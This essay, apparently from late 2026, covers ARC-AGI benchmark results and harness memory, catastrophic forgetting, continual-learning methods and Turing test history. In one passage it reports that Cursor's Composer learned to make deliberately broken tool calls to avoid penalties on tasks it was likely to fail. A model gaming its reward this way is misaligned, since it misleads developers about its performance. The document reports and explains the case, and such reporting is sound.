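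Higher scores on ARC-AGI-2 at first cost much more per puzzle. The winning contest entry of 2025 solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model at the time, solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and that a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% at about $30. That system used a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a solution, tests it on the example pairs and revises it if it fails. The examples check a solution much as Lean checks a proof, although a wrong rule can also fit all of them.

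The price soon fell. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by the summer of 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% on both tests at a negligible cost per puzzle. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the new contest winner had solved 91.25% of the private puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones usually add something new.

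One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys and watch what moves to find out which shape it controls. It then has to learn what blocks its way, what ends the level, how to deal with the guards and where the patrols will go next. The earlier puzzles came with examples of right answers, but here the player has to decide what to try and what to aim for.

Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People were able to solve every game. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Under the scoring rule the foundation announced at launch, a level's score is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the system's number of actions. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that also needs 20 gets full marks, one that needs 40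 gets 25%, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that a system failed, or that it succeeded after a lot of trial and error.

ARC Prize made 25 games public and kept the others hidden. It reports scores under two conditions that use different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes pictures to the model and carries out its moves.

| Model | Score reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
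|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | spring 2026 | 0.50% | none reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | none reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | none reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | none reported |

The December figures come from Faisal's account of the results the foundation released on 4 December. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks earlier, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The best score on the Standard harness had risen from half a per cent to more than 80% in nine months.

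### What each harness keeps

A model's weights stay fixed during a game, so anything it has learned while playing has to be in the input it receives before its next move. The two harnesses supply different amounts of that input.

With the Standard harness, the model writes notes and decides which of them to carry forward. Its other reasoning is lost, including guesses it rejected. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the record gets long, it also replaces older material with a summary, called compaction, instead of cutting it off.

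Suppose a player steps on a red tile early in a game and nothing happens. Thirty moves later, it is looking for a switch. A player that still has its earlier reasoning can rule out the red tile at once, but one whose notes contain only "reach the blue door" may test it again.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that it matters a great deal whether the model can keep its thoughts between moves. With the Standard harness, which discards them, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps them, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, so thinking longer before each move made almost no difference. With the Standard harness, Astra was probably spending much of its effort repeating reasoning it had already done. Consistent with this, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49%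 fewer tokens across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. Astra's Standard score with no reasoning at all fits less well, because at 35.2% it was twice the score at low effort.

Keeping the reasoning also saved money. The best Standard run cost $26,098 for the whole hidden set, and the best Provider Adapter run cost $18,817. Both were expensive compared with paying people, who received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

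OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports overall scores for the model of 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. That is nearly a fivefold rise rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games.

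Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Chollet accepts features like OpenAI's as long as the company did not develop them for the test and every customer can use them. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. The Provider Adapter harness seems better for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down.

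The two scores therefore differ mostly because of memory. Astra's weights were the same in both conditions, and with its reasoning intact it could work out the rules of nearly every game. It was much worse at judging which of its discoveries it would need later. That is a weakness in a learner, but developers can largely make up for it with software, at least within one game. Neither harness permanently updates the model's weights with what it has learned.

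### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes, written in a shorthand nobody had given it, give some idea of how it learned. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow, shrink and turn, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours and the order of the steps matters. In another game, it noted the turn, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

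A model's description of its own reasoning can be wrong. Claude, for example, said it carried digits when adding 36 and 59, but it didn't. Astra's notes are better evidence of its reasoning because it had to rely on them. With the Standard harness, the notes were its record of earlier moves, so any rule it discovered in one move and used twenty moves later had to be in them.

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs, using a harness called PRO-LONG. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program checked Astra's predictions against what happened on the screen. This is much closer to forming and testing a theory than to answering from similar past cases. But the results are for the model together with its tools, and the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

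### Fewer actions than people

The strongest evidence for general learning is how little experience Astra needed. In the Provider Adapter runs at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A system that tried random moves until something worked would have needed many more actions than a person. The games were hidden, so Astra could not have memorised their solutions.

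ARC Prize noticed that leading models tend either to fail a game or to play it about as efficiently as people, rarely wasting many moves once they have grasped how it works. Faisal reports that the organisers see the same abilities in the games and in the year's mathematical proofs: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. If that is right, Astra's skill at the games is part of a broader set of abilities.

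The human baseline leaves out players who gave up on a level, which probably makes it harder to beat, but other features of the test favour the model. People earned a bonus for completing games and had 90 minutes to play about nine of them, so they had a reason to finish quickly and less reason to use few moves. The test also counts actions but not the thinking before them. A model can write thousands of tokens before it presses a key, while a person may find it easier to press the key and see what happens. Astra's result therefore shows that it needed little experience of each game, but not that it needed little computation.

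Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics for Astra after the launch. Small differences between the figures deserve little weight, but the gap is large when a model uses half as many actions as the median player.

### How unfamiliar the games were

Whether Astra learned the games from scratch depends on what it had practised before. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded in January 2026 that leading models still reasoned well only about the kinds of thing their training had covered. People can often reason about a new puzzle even when they know almost nothing related to it. In its earlier analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize had said that AI could reliably automate a task if the model's training covered the relevant knowledge and the result could be checked.

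The report also warned of a new form of contamination. ARC Prize had given Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of digits, without mentioning ARC or saying which digit stood for which colour. The model still named the colours that ARC uses in its reasoning. It had apparently been trained on so many ARC puzzles that it recognised the format. That training could help it even with a puzzle it had not seen, because it had already learned what sort of rule to look for.

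The same could be true of games. Developers can study the 25 public ones, build thousands of others with keys, doors, switches and patrols, and let a model practise on them. A hidden game might then be a new combination of mechanisms the model knows well. In Chollet's formula, this practice would count as experience, and Astra would no longer look more efficient than a person who had never played such a game. Outsiders cannot check how much Astra practised. Most people also have some experience of video games. But a model that quickly learns new games after practising on thousands of the same type has still acquired a skill at learning, though perhaps a narrow one.

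The games are also simpler than most work. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn what a button does there by pressing it once. If a button worked only 80% of the time, a player who pressed it once and saw nothing happen could not safely conclude that it was useless. An office worker faces much more of this uncertainty, and the goal often changes halfway through the task.

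Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a less tidy test, held in November, in which nine language models wrote programs to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. It then had to do the task in scenes with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 scored attempts, with full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But none of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

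The main obstacle was grasping, so the failures are better evidence about hand control than about learning in general. Still, the best model could not learn to pick up a shirt in five practice runs, though it can master a new maze in a few dozen moves. This fits the view that how fast a model learns something depends heavily on what it has already learned.

### Small systems that solve the puzzles

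Several tiny systems do surprisingly well on the first two tests, which is relevant to whether learning from few examples requires scale. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper awards to work on some of the earliest of these systems.

| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | small network, trained on one puzzle at a time | 20 to 34% | about 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | about 45% | about 8% |
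| Cognizant's model | 75 million parameters | about 76% | about 17% |
| Contest entry reported by Faisal | 76 million parameters | none reported | 35.69% |
| AlexNot | no neural network | none reported | 13.33% |

The scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of puzzles, some of them public. Even so, a network with 76 million parameters, about 13,000 times smaller than one with a trillion, solved over a third of the puzzles on a test that every leading model had failed in early 2025.

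These systems replace general knowledge with a design that suits the task. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a separate internal state, and repeatedly improves both. Cognizant's network represents each cell by its row and column, and trains on altered versions of the example grids. Such alterations might include rotating a grid or swapping its colours. Training the network from scratch and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

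AlexNot, which Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe, does not use a neural network at all. It searches for programs that turn each example input into its output:

1. It builds candidate programs from simple operations.
2. It scores each one by how accurately it reproduces the examples and how short it is.
3. It keeps the best programs, alters them, and repeats the process.

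Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the kind of knowledge people have from early childhood, guide AlexNot's search. AlexNot prefers short programs, so it chooses "keep the largest shape" over a long list of instructions that fits the same examples. It takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The search evidently solves some puzzles that the network misses. Case and Danger think this result favours systems that use both methods, and they do not want the field to abandon neural networks.

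In late 2025 ARC Prize wrote that AGI remained unsolved and still needed new ideas. The small systems support a narrower claim, that scale is not always necessary. They can find a rule from three or four examples without training on internet text, so this kind of learning does not depend on a large store of facts. They also give reason for caution about high scores on the first two tests, since a system can get them and be unable to do anything else. Cognizant's model, for example, cannot answer a question in English or learn a new tax form.

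In Chollet's terms, the designers of the small systems supplied much of the solution as priors. They knew that every problem would be a coloured grid with a simple rule, and they built that into the program. A general assistant has to recognise what kind of problem it faces before it can search for a rule. So far, all the systems that can do this across many subjects have been large. Scale seems to provide that breadth, though a good search method can make it possible to learn from a few examples within one format.

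The ARC-AGI-3 contest supports the same conclusion. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, above GPT-6 Astra's score on the Standard harness, using open-source software that runs offline. The winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest came second, 1.4 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). But contestants may build software specifically for these games, and they were tested on a different hidden set from Astra. Their results show that a specialised system can learn such games cheaply, whereas Astra was not built only to play them.

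### From learning to invention

The second test is almost solved and the third is not far from it. The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas, not just apply known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

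This would be a harder test, but it would measure something different. Most people can learn the rules of a new game in a few minutes, but very few ever invent an important idea. A model that failed ARC-AGI-4 might still learn as well as an ordinary person. For an assistant, a more relevant extension of ARC-AGI-3 would keep the hidden games but make them less predictable, change the goal partway through, and bring back an old game weeks later.

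## Keeping what was learned on the job

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves, but if it played the game again weeks later without its notes, it would have to start from scratch. An AI assistant in an office would also have to relearn its work without notes, and much of that work depends on things people learned last month.

### Six months in one office

Suppose a small accounting firm starts using an assistant in January. In the first session, an accountant explains that "Harlow" is a client and not the town, corrects a formula, and says that payments above £5,000 need two signatures. The assistant applies all this for the rest of the session. It may also pick up things nobody states, such as that this accountant always wants totals before tax.

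When the session ends, the software clears the context window. The corrections have not changed the weights, so the next session starts with no knowledge of the firm unless other software supplies it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it much like an attached file. The next session can use the rule about signatures or the preference for totals before tax only if somebody saved it in a note.

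By June the firm has raised the limit to £10,000 and made an exception for one client, and the accountant has explained some of the rules a dozen times. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports the same complaint in December, that firms have to keep guiding their models as if they were new employees. The article covers the launch of a company that sells a remedy, but the complaint fits how the models work.

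The assistant could keep six months of experience in the context window, in notes outside the model, or in the weights. The weights already store what the model learned in training, and adding new experience to them can damage that earlier learning.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new data makes a model worse at something it learned earlier. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the idea to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and says that it is still a practical problem in large language models. A network with only two weights is enough to show it:

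1. The network predicts how many days a payment takes. It starts with weight a for every payment and adds weight b if the payment goes abroad.
2. It trains on domestic payments, which take 4 days. Training sets a to 4 and leaves b at 0.
3. It then trains only on foreign payments, which take 10 days. Its forecast of 4 is too low by 6. Both weights affect this forecast equally, so training raises each by 3, which makes a = 7 and b = 3.
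4. The forecast for foreign payments is now right. The forecast for domestic payments has risen from 4 to 7, although nothing about them has changed.

The values a = 4 and b = 6 would fit both kinds of payment, but training on foreign payments alone doesn't favor them. Each weight in a language model helps with many tasks, so learning about one firm's payments can disturb seemingly unrelated skills.

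IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three groups of remedies, all of which would work here. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so the domestic payments return a to 4 while b rises to 6. Regularisation limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. If it holds a at 4, b again has to rise to 6. The third remedy adds capacity. Developers freeze both weights and train a new one for foreign payments.

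A popular way to add capacity is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. Adapters take little compute to train, but using them to teach a model a very different subject would be unwieldy, like turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual with sticky notes.

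People also forget, but usually gradually. One explanation is that the brain has a fast memory and a slow one. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in groups of nerve cells that overlap little, while the neocortex changes its connections slowly. In 1995 the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus later replays its memories so the neocortex can learn them alongside older ones. In an assistant, the context window and the notes resemble the fast memory, and the weights resemble the slow one. Most assistants have nothing that regularly moves a user's lessons into the weights.

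Some designs imitate this division. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that updates its weights during use when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, a later Google method, lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. Its prototype, Hope, beat a standard language model design on tests of text prediction and common sense. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's magazine that these results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

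### What a very long context costs

Another option is to leave the weights alone and keep the whole six months in the context window. If the firm's documents and conversations come to 80,000 tokens per working day, 125 working days produce 10 million tokens. Transformer reports that several models have context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, which would hold two and a half to five weeks of this material.

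The text itself would take up only about 40 MB. But the model also has to store its own working description of every token, called the key-value cache. In each layer, every token gets a set of keys, which later tokens use to find it, and a set of values, which contain the information it passes on. A typical large model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (groups of numbers that do this in parallel) of 128 numbers, and stores each number in 2 bytes. The cache for one token then takes

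2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 counts keys and values. That is about 330 KB per token, or 3.3 TB for 10 million tokens. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 TB at the same precision, and all its users share them, whereas the cache would serve a single accounting firm.

Newer designs can reduce this by storing each number less precisely, compressing each layer's keys and values into a shorter list, or limiting most layers to the last few thousand tokens. The table applies these methods to the same model.

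| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 328 KB | 3.3 TB |
| 1 byte per number instead of 2 | 164 KB | 1.6 TB |
| 576 numbers per layer instead of 2,048 | 92 KB | 0.9 TB |
| Only 10 of the 80 layers keep the whole text | 41 KB | 0.4 TB |
| 576 numbers per layer, in 10 layers | 12 KB | 0.1 TB |

The savings are large, but the cache still grows with every token. The model also has to read it to write each new token. At 8 TB a second, reading the original cache would take 0.4 seconds per token, or more than three minutes for a reply of 500 tokens.

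Even when the material fits, a model may use it badly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that documents interfered with one another as the context grew, so the researchers gave the model only an eighth of their largest collections. The model also did much worse when they replaced ordinary names with nonsense words. A firm's project names and abbreviations might cause similar trouble, though the study did not test this.

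### What notes preserve and what they miss

Notes take far less computation, because software can save a few thousand words and load only those that seem relevant. They work well for explicit facts and rules, and a user can read and correct them. *Transformer* compares a model that relies on notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

The weakness of notes is that somebody has to decide what to write before knowing what will matter. In January the assistant might write "two signatures above £5,000" without recording the reason, which was that the bank had once rejected a payment. If the firm changes banks in May, nobody can tell from the note that the rule may no longer be needed. The same weakness lowered GPT-6 Astra's score at unfamiliar games when it had only its notes to rely on. Notes also go out of date, and a search may return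 the £5,000 limit without the later change to £10,000.

*Continual Learning Bench*, a 2026 test by Parth Asawa and colleagues, measures how much agents learn from a series of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, database searches and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in a series share something an agent can discover, such as how a software project is organised. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* defines an agent's "gain" as its score minus the score of the same system without memory. An agent that scores 60 with memory and 50 without it has therefore learned more than one that scores 80 with memory and 79 without it.

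An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) found that agents often drew too much from their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had found. Dedicated memory systems did not fix this, and simply keeping earlier material in the context window worked better. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do better. The result still suggests that saving more notes is not enough, because an agent also has to recognise when an old lesson applies.

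An assistant can improve its notes between sessions. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) describes "sleep-time compute", in which an idle model studies stored material and writes down conclusions that may be useful later. On two sets of mathematics problems, this cut the compute needed to answer at a given accuracy to about a fifth. When several questions concerned the same material, the average cost per question, including the preparation, fell by a factor of 2.5. The method helped most when the questions were easy to predict from the material, so it would suit the firm's monthly accounts better than unexpected requests.

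### Learning from context and learning from training

Fine-tuning is the usual way to put new material into the weights. Lampinen and colleagues compared it with placing the same material in the context window, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one experiment, the model learned descriptions of invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. The researchers then gave the model the description and asked for the name.

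The model answered nearly every question correctly when all the descriptions were in its context, but almost none after fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first. Fine-tuning had taught it to produce the description when given the name, but not to recall the name from the description. An assistant trained on "Ms Ortiz approves travel" might likewise fail when someone asks who approves travel.

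The researchers narrowed this gap by first having a model reason about the training material. It rephrased and reversed statements, and drew conclusions from several documents at once. They added these sentences to the training data and fine-tuned on the larger set. The model then did about as well on the celebrity test as it had with everything in context, and better on several other tests. The original data already implied all the added sentences, so the improvement came from using more compute on the same information.

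The advantage of context was smaller in other experiments. When the facts belonged to a larger system of categories, the model could sometimes reverse them after ordinary fine-tuning. On some tests, including one of logical deduction, a smaller Gemini model did better after fine-tuning than with the material in context. Both models are now old, and the researchers tested no other model family. The experiments are good evidence that training on a fact does not guarantee flexible use of it, but they do not show how large the difference is in current assistants.

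### Moving lessons into the weights

Context distillation uses in-context learning to improve a model's weights. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher gets detailed instructions or examples, and the student is trained to give the same answers without them.

Snell tested this on addition. A small model first learned to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the steps, reaching 93% accuracy. He then trained it to give the teacher's final answers directly. Its accuracy without written steps rose from 0% to 94.7%, and it needed an eighth as many tokens. A larger model improved only from 1% to 17%, though it also got better at simple word problems that required addition. To prevent forgetting, he mixed 10,000 new examples with about 65,000 examples of other tasks, a form of replay.

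*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that makes a model forget less than it would if it copied an expert's answers word for word. The student writes its own answer to a question. The teacher, which has also seen an expert's answer, then assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each step, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Because the student practises on text it would write anyway, its weights need to change less than if it copied the expert. The researchers think this is why it forgets less.

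A model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medicine, one after another, without getting worse at the earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, the earlier skills declined as soon as training moved on to a new one.

They also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. Some questions asked for a fact directly. Others, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, required the model to use several facts.

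| Method | Direct questions answered fully correctly | Indirect questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article supplied in context | 91% | 100% |

The method worked better in larger models. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion parameters, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and 7 points at 14 billion. This gives supporters of scaling some encouragement, because larger models learn better in context and can therefore teach themselves better. But the method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remained. It also used prepared expert answers. The accounting firm would need a model that learns from ordinary conversations with users, which the researchers leave to future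 work.

Richard Sutton, who thinks a system should never stop learning, wants to change the training algorithm. He told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues developed it for a related problem, in which a network that learns many tasks in turn gets worse at learning new ones. In one experiment, a network had to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

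Continual backpropagation estimates how much each unit of the network contributes and regularly replaces a few of the least useful with new ones. This kept the network able to learn. But a network can remain good at learning and still forget, and replacing units that seem useless might erase a skill the network rarely needs. These results support Sutton's view that ordinary training gradually makes a network less able to learn, but they do not show that his method can stop a large language model from forgetting.

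### Whether the weights need to change

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that continual learning needs a special solution. Transformer quotes him as writing that if developers keep scaling, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Other supporters of scaling also expect longer context windows to make weight updates unnecessary.

Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that a cache that keeps growing as a model learns from more users is "just not scalable", and that people compress their experience as they learn, in a way that helps them generalise. He also thinks the laboratories waste what their models encounter in use. By his estimate, 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to running models for users, and none of that work improves the model.

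The figures for the accounting firm support Patel on storage. At 2.5 bits per token, its 10 million tokens contain about 25 million bits of information. LoRA adapters can store at least 2 bits per weight, so one with 12.5 million weights could in principle hold all of it in 25 MB, compared with 3.3 TB for the original cache. Training the adapter to store this information would be hard in practice, because Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had to be trained on a fact hundreds of times to store it efficiently, and the accountant would rather explain a rule once. Software would have to turn that one explanation into many practice examples, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

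Patel's claim about generalisation has less support. Networks that learn a rule late in training show that compression can help. But in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, plain fine-tuning usually generalised worse than putting the material in context. In those by Shenfeld and colleagues, the best-trained model came close to, but did not beat, a model given the right article in context. That comparison favoured context, since a real search would sometimes find the wrong article. So far, the clearer advantage of changing the weights is that it makes models cheaper and faster to run. Snell's model, for example, no longer had to write out its sums.

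Which side is right may depend on what the assistant has to retain. A payment limit that changes twice a year belongs in a note, where anyone can correct it. A feel for which of a client's figures look wrong, built up from hundreds of cases, is hard to write down and would take up a lot of context. Weight updates seem most useful for this kind of learning, but none of these experiments tested it.

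### Assistants that learn from their users

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued in March 2026 that current AI systems do all their learning before release, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. That is true of most assistants, but at least one, the software company Cursor's programming assistant Composer, is a partial exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version. It can release an update as often as every five hours.

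In a comparison test with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in their code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned some unwanted behavior, such as deliberately making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company had been discarding attempts with broken calls, so Composer avoided a penalty by making them. The company fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

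Composer's weights change with use, but every user gets the same new weights. The process retains what helps many programmers and cannot store one firm's rules separately. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations. Goodhart, at IBM, points out that companies rely on fixed weights so that a model that worked yesterday still works today, and that a model which behaved differently for each user would create security and consistency problems. Shared weights could also expose one firm's confidential information in answers given to another.

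The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more radical experiment from November, in which an open model with 27 billion parameters examined its answers to practice math problems, then edited some of its own weights directly, without ordinary training. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and nobody outside the team is known to have repeated the result. Every session also started from the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate.

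Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Self-distillation came closest to this in the laboratory and Composer in actual use, but neither gives an individual office an assistant whose weights retain what its staff teach it. When the accountant opens a new session in June, the assistant still has to get the £10,000 limit from a note, a file or the accountant.

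## Forecasts of an assistant with general understanding

No assistant yet learns an office's work the way a new employee does, and forecasters disagree about when one will. Their dates for general AI range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are forecasting different things. The earliest forecasters focused on conversation. They estimated how much storage or computing power a machine would need to behave like a person, then worked out when computers would have it.

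### Conversation from hardware

In 1950 Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000, computers with about 10^9 bits of storage would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these numbers were a prediction, not the criterion for passing. Turing's criterion was whether the machine deceived interrogators as often as a man did when he pretended to be a woman.

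Turing expected the programming to be the hard part. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so 60 people working at his speed would need 50 years to fill a store of 10^9 digits. He therefore suggested building a simpler machine that could learn like a child, and teaching it.

Computers had the storage Turing predicted by 2000, when an ordinary personal computer had about 10^9 bits of working memory, but they could not yet converse as well as he predicted. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test after fooling a third of the judges. That would have met Turing's prediction 14 years late, but few researchers accepted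 it as a sign of intelligence.

In 1997, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when computers would match the brain. He started from the retina, because engineers had written programs that detect edges and movement about as well as it does. Those programs needed roughly a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina's processing tissue, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. From the falling price of computing, he concluded that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. A 2022 gaming graphics card performs close to 10^14 calculations per second, so the hardware forecast was about right, although instructions and calculations are not quite the same unit. Moravec also assumed that suitable software would appear once the hardware was there.

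According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, using software based on models of the brain. He thought these models would follow from advances in brain scanning, which he believed was improving exponentially. In 2002 he bet on this forecast against Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, with $20,000 at stake.

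They agreed on a much harder test than five minutes of chat. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

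With only three judges, the result depends partly on luck. A machine that fooled each judge half the time, independently of the others, would meet the first condition in half of all trials.

Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win his bet that a machine will pass the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he did not claim victory after the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. If he wins with a language model, his reasoning will have been only half right, even though his date was good, because developers built these models by training on text rather than by copying the brain.

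### What the Turing tests found

A program first passed the short Turing test convincingly in 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then choose which was the human. They published the full study, with a longer test added, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

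| Program | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

Interrogators spotted ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, in 77% of the short games, which shows that Turing's 70% threshold was modest. GPT-4.5 far surpassed that threshold, since interrogators picked the real person in only 27% of its games. Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early, and he seems to have underestimated the storage needed. At 16 bits per parameter, LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, more than 6,000 times his figure, though a smaller model might also have passed.

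The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not outperform ELIZA by a statistically significant margin. Ben Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. A general learner needs that ability, and the model seems to have been weak in it even though the plain instructions stated that it was in a Turing test.

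The interrogators mostly didn't test learning or reasoning. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Not knowing something was among the more reliable signs of a real person. Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". An interrogator could have taught both witnesses an invented operation and asked them to apply it to a new case, but the test lets interrogators choose their own questions.

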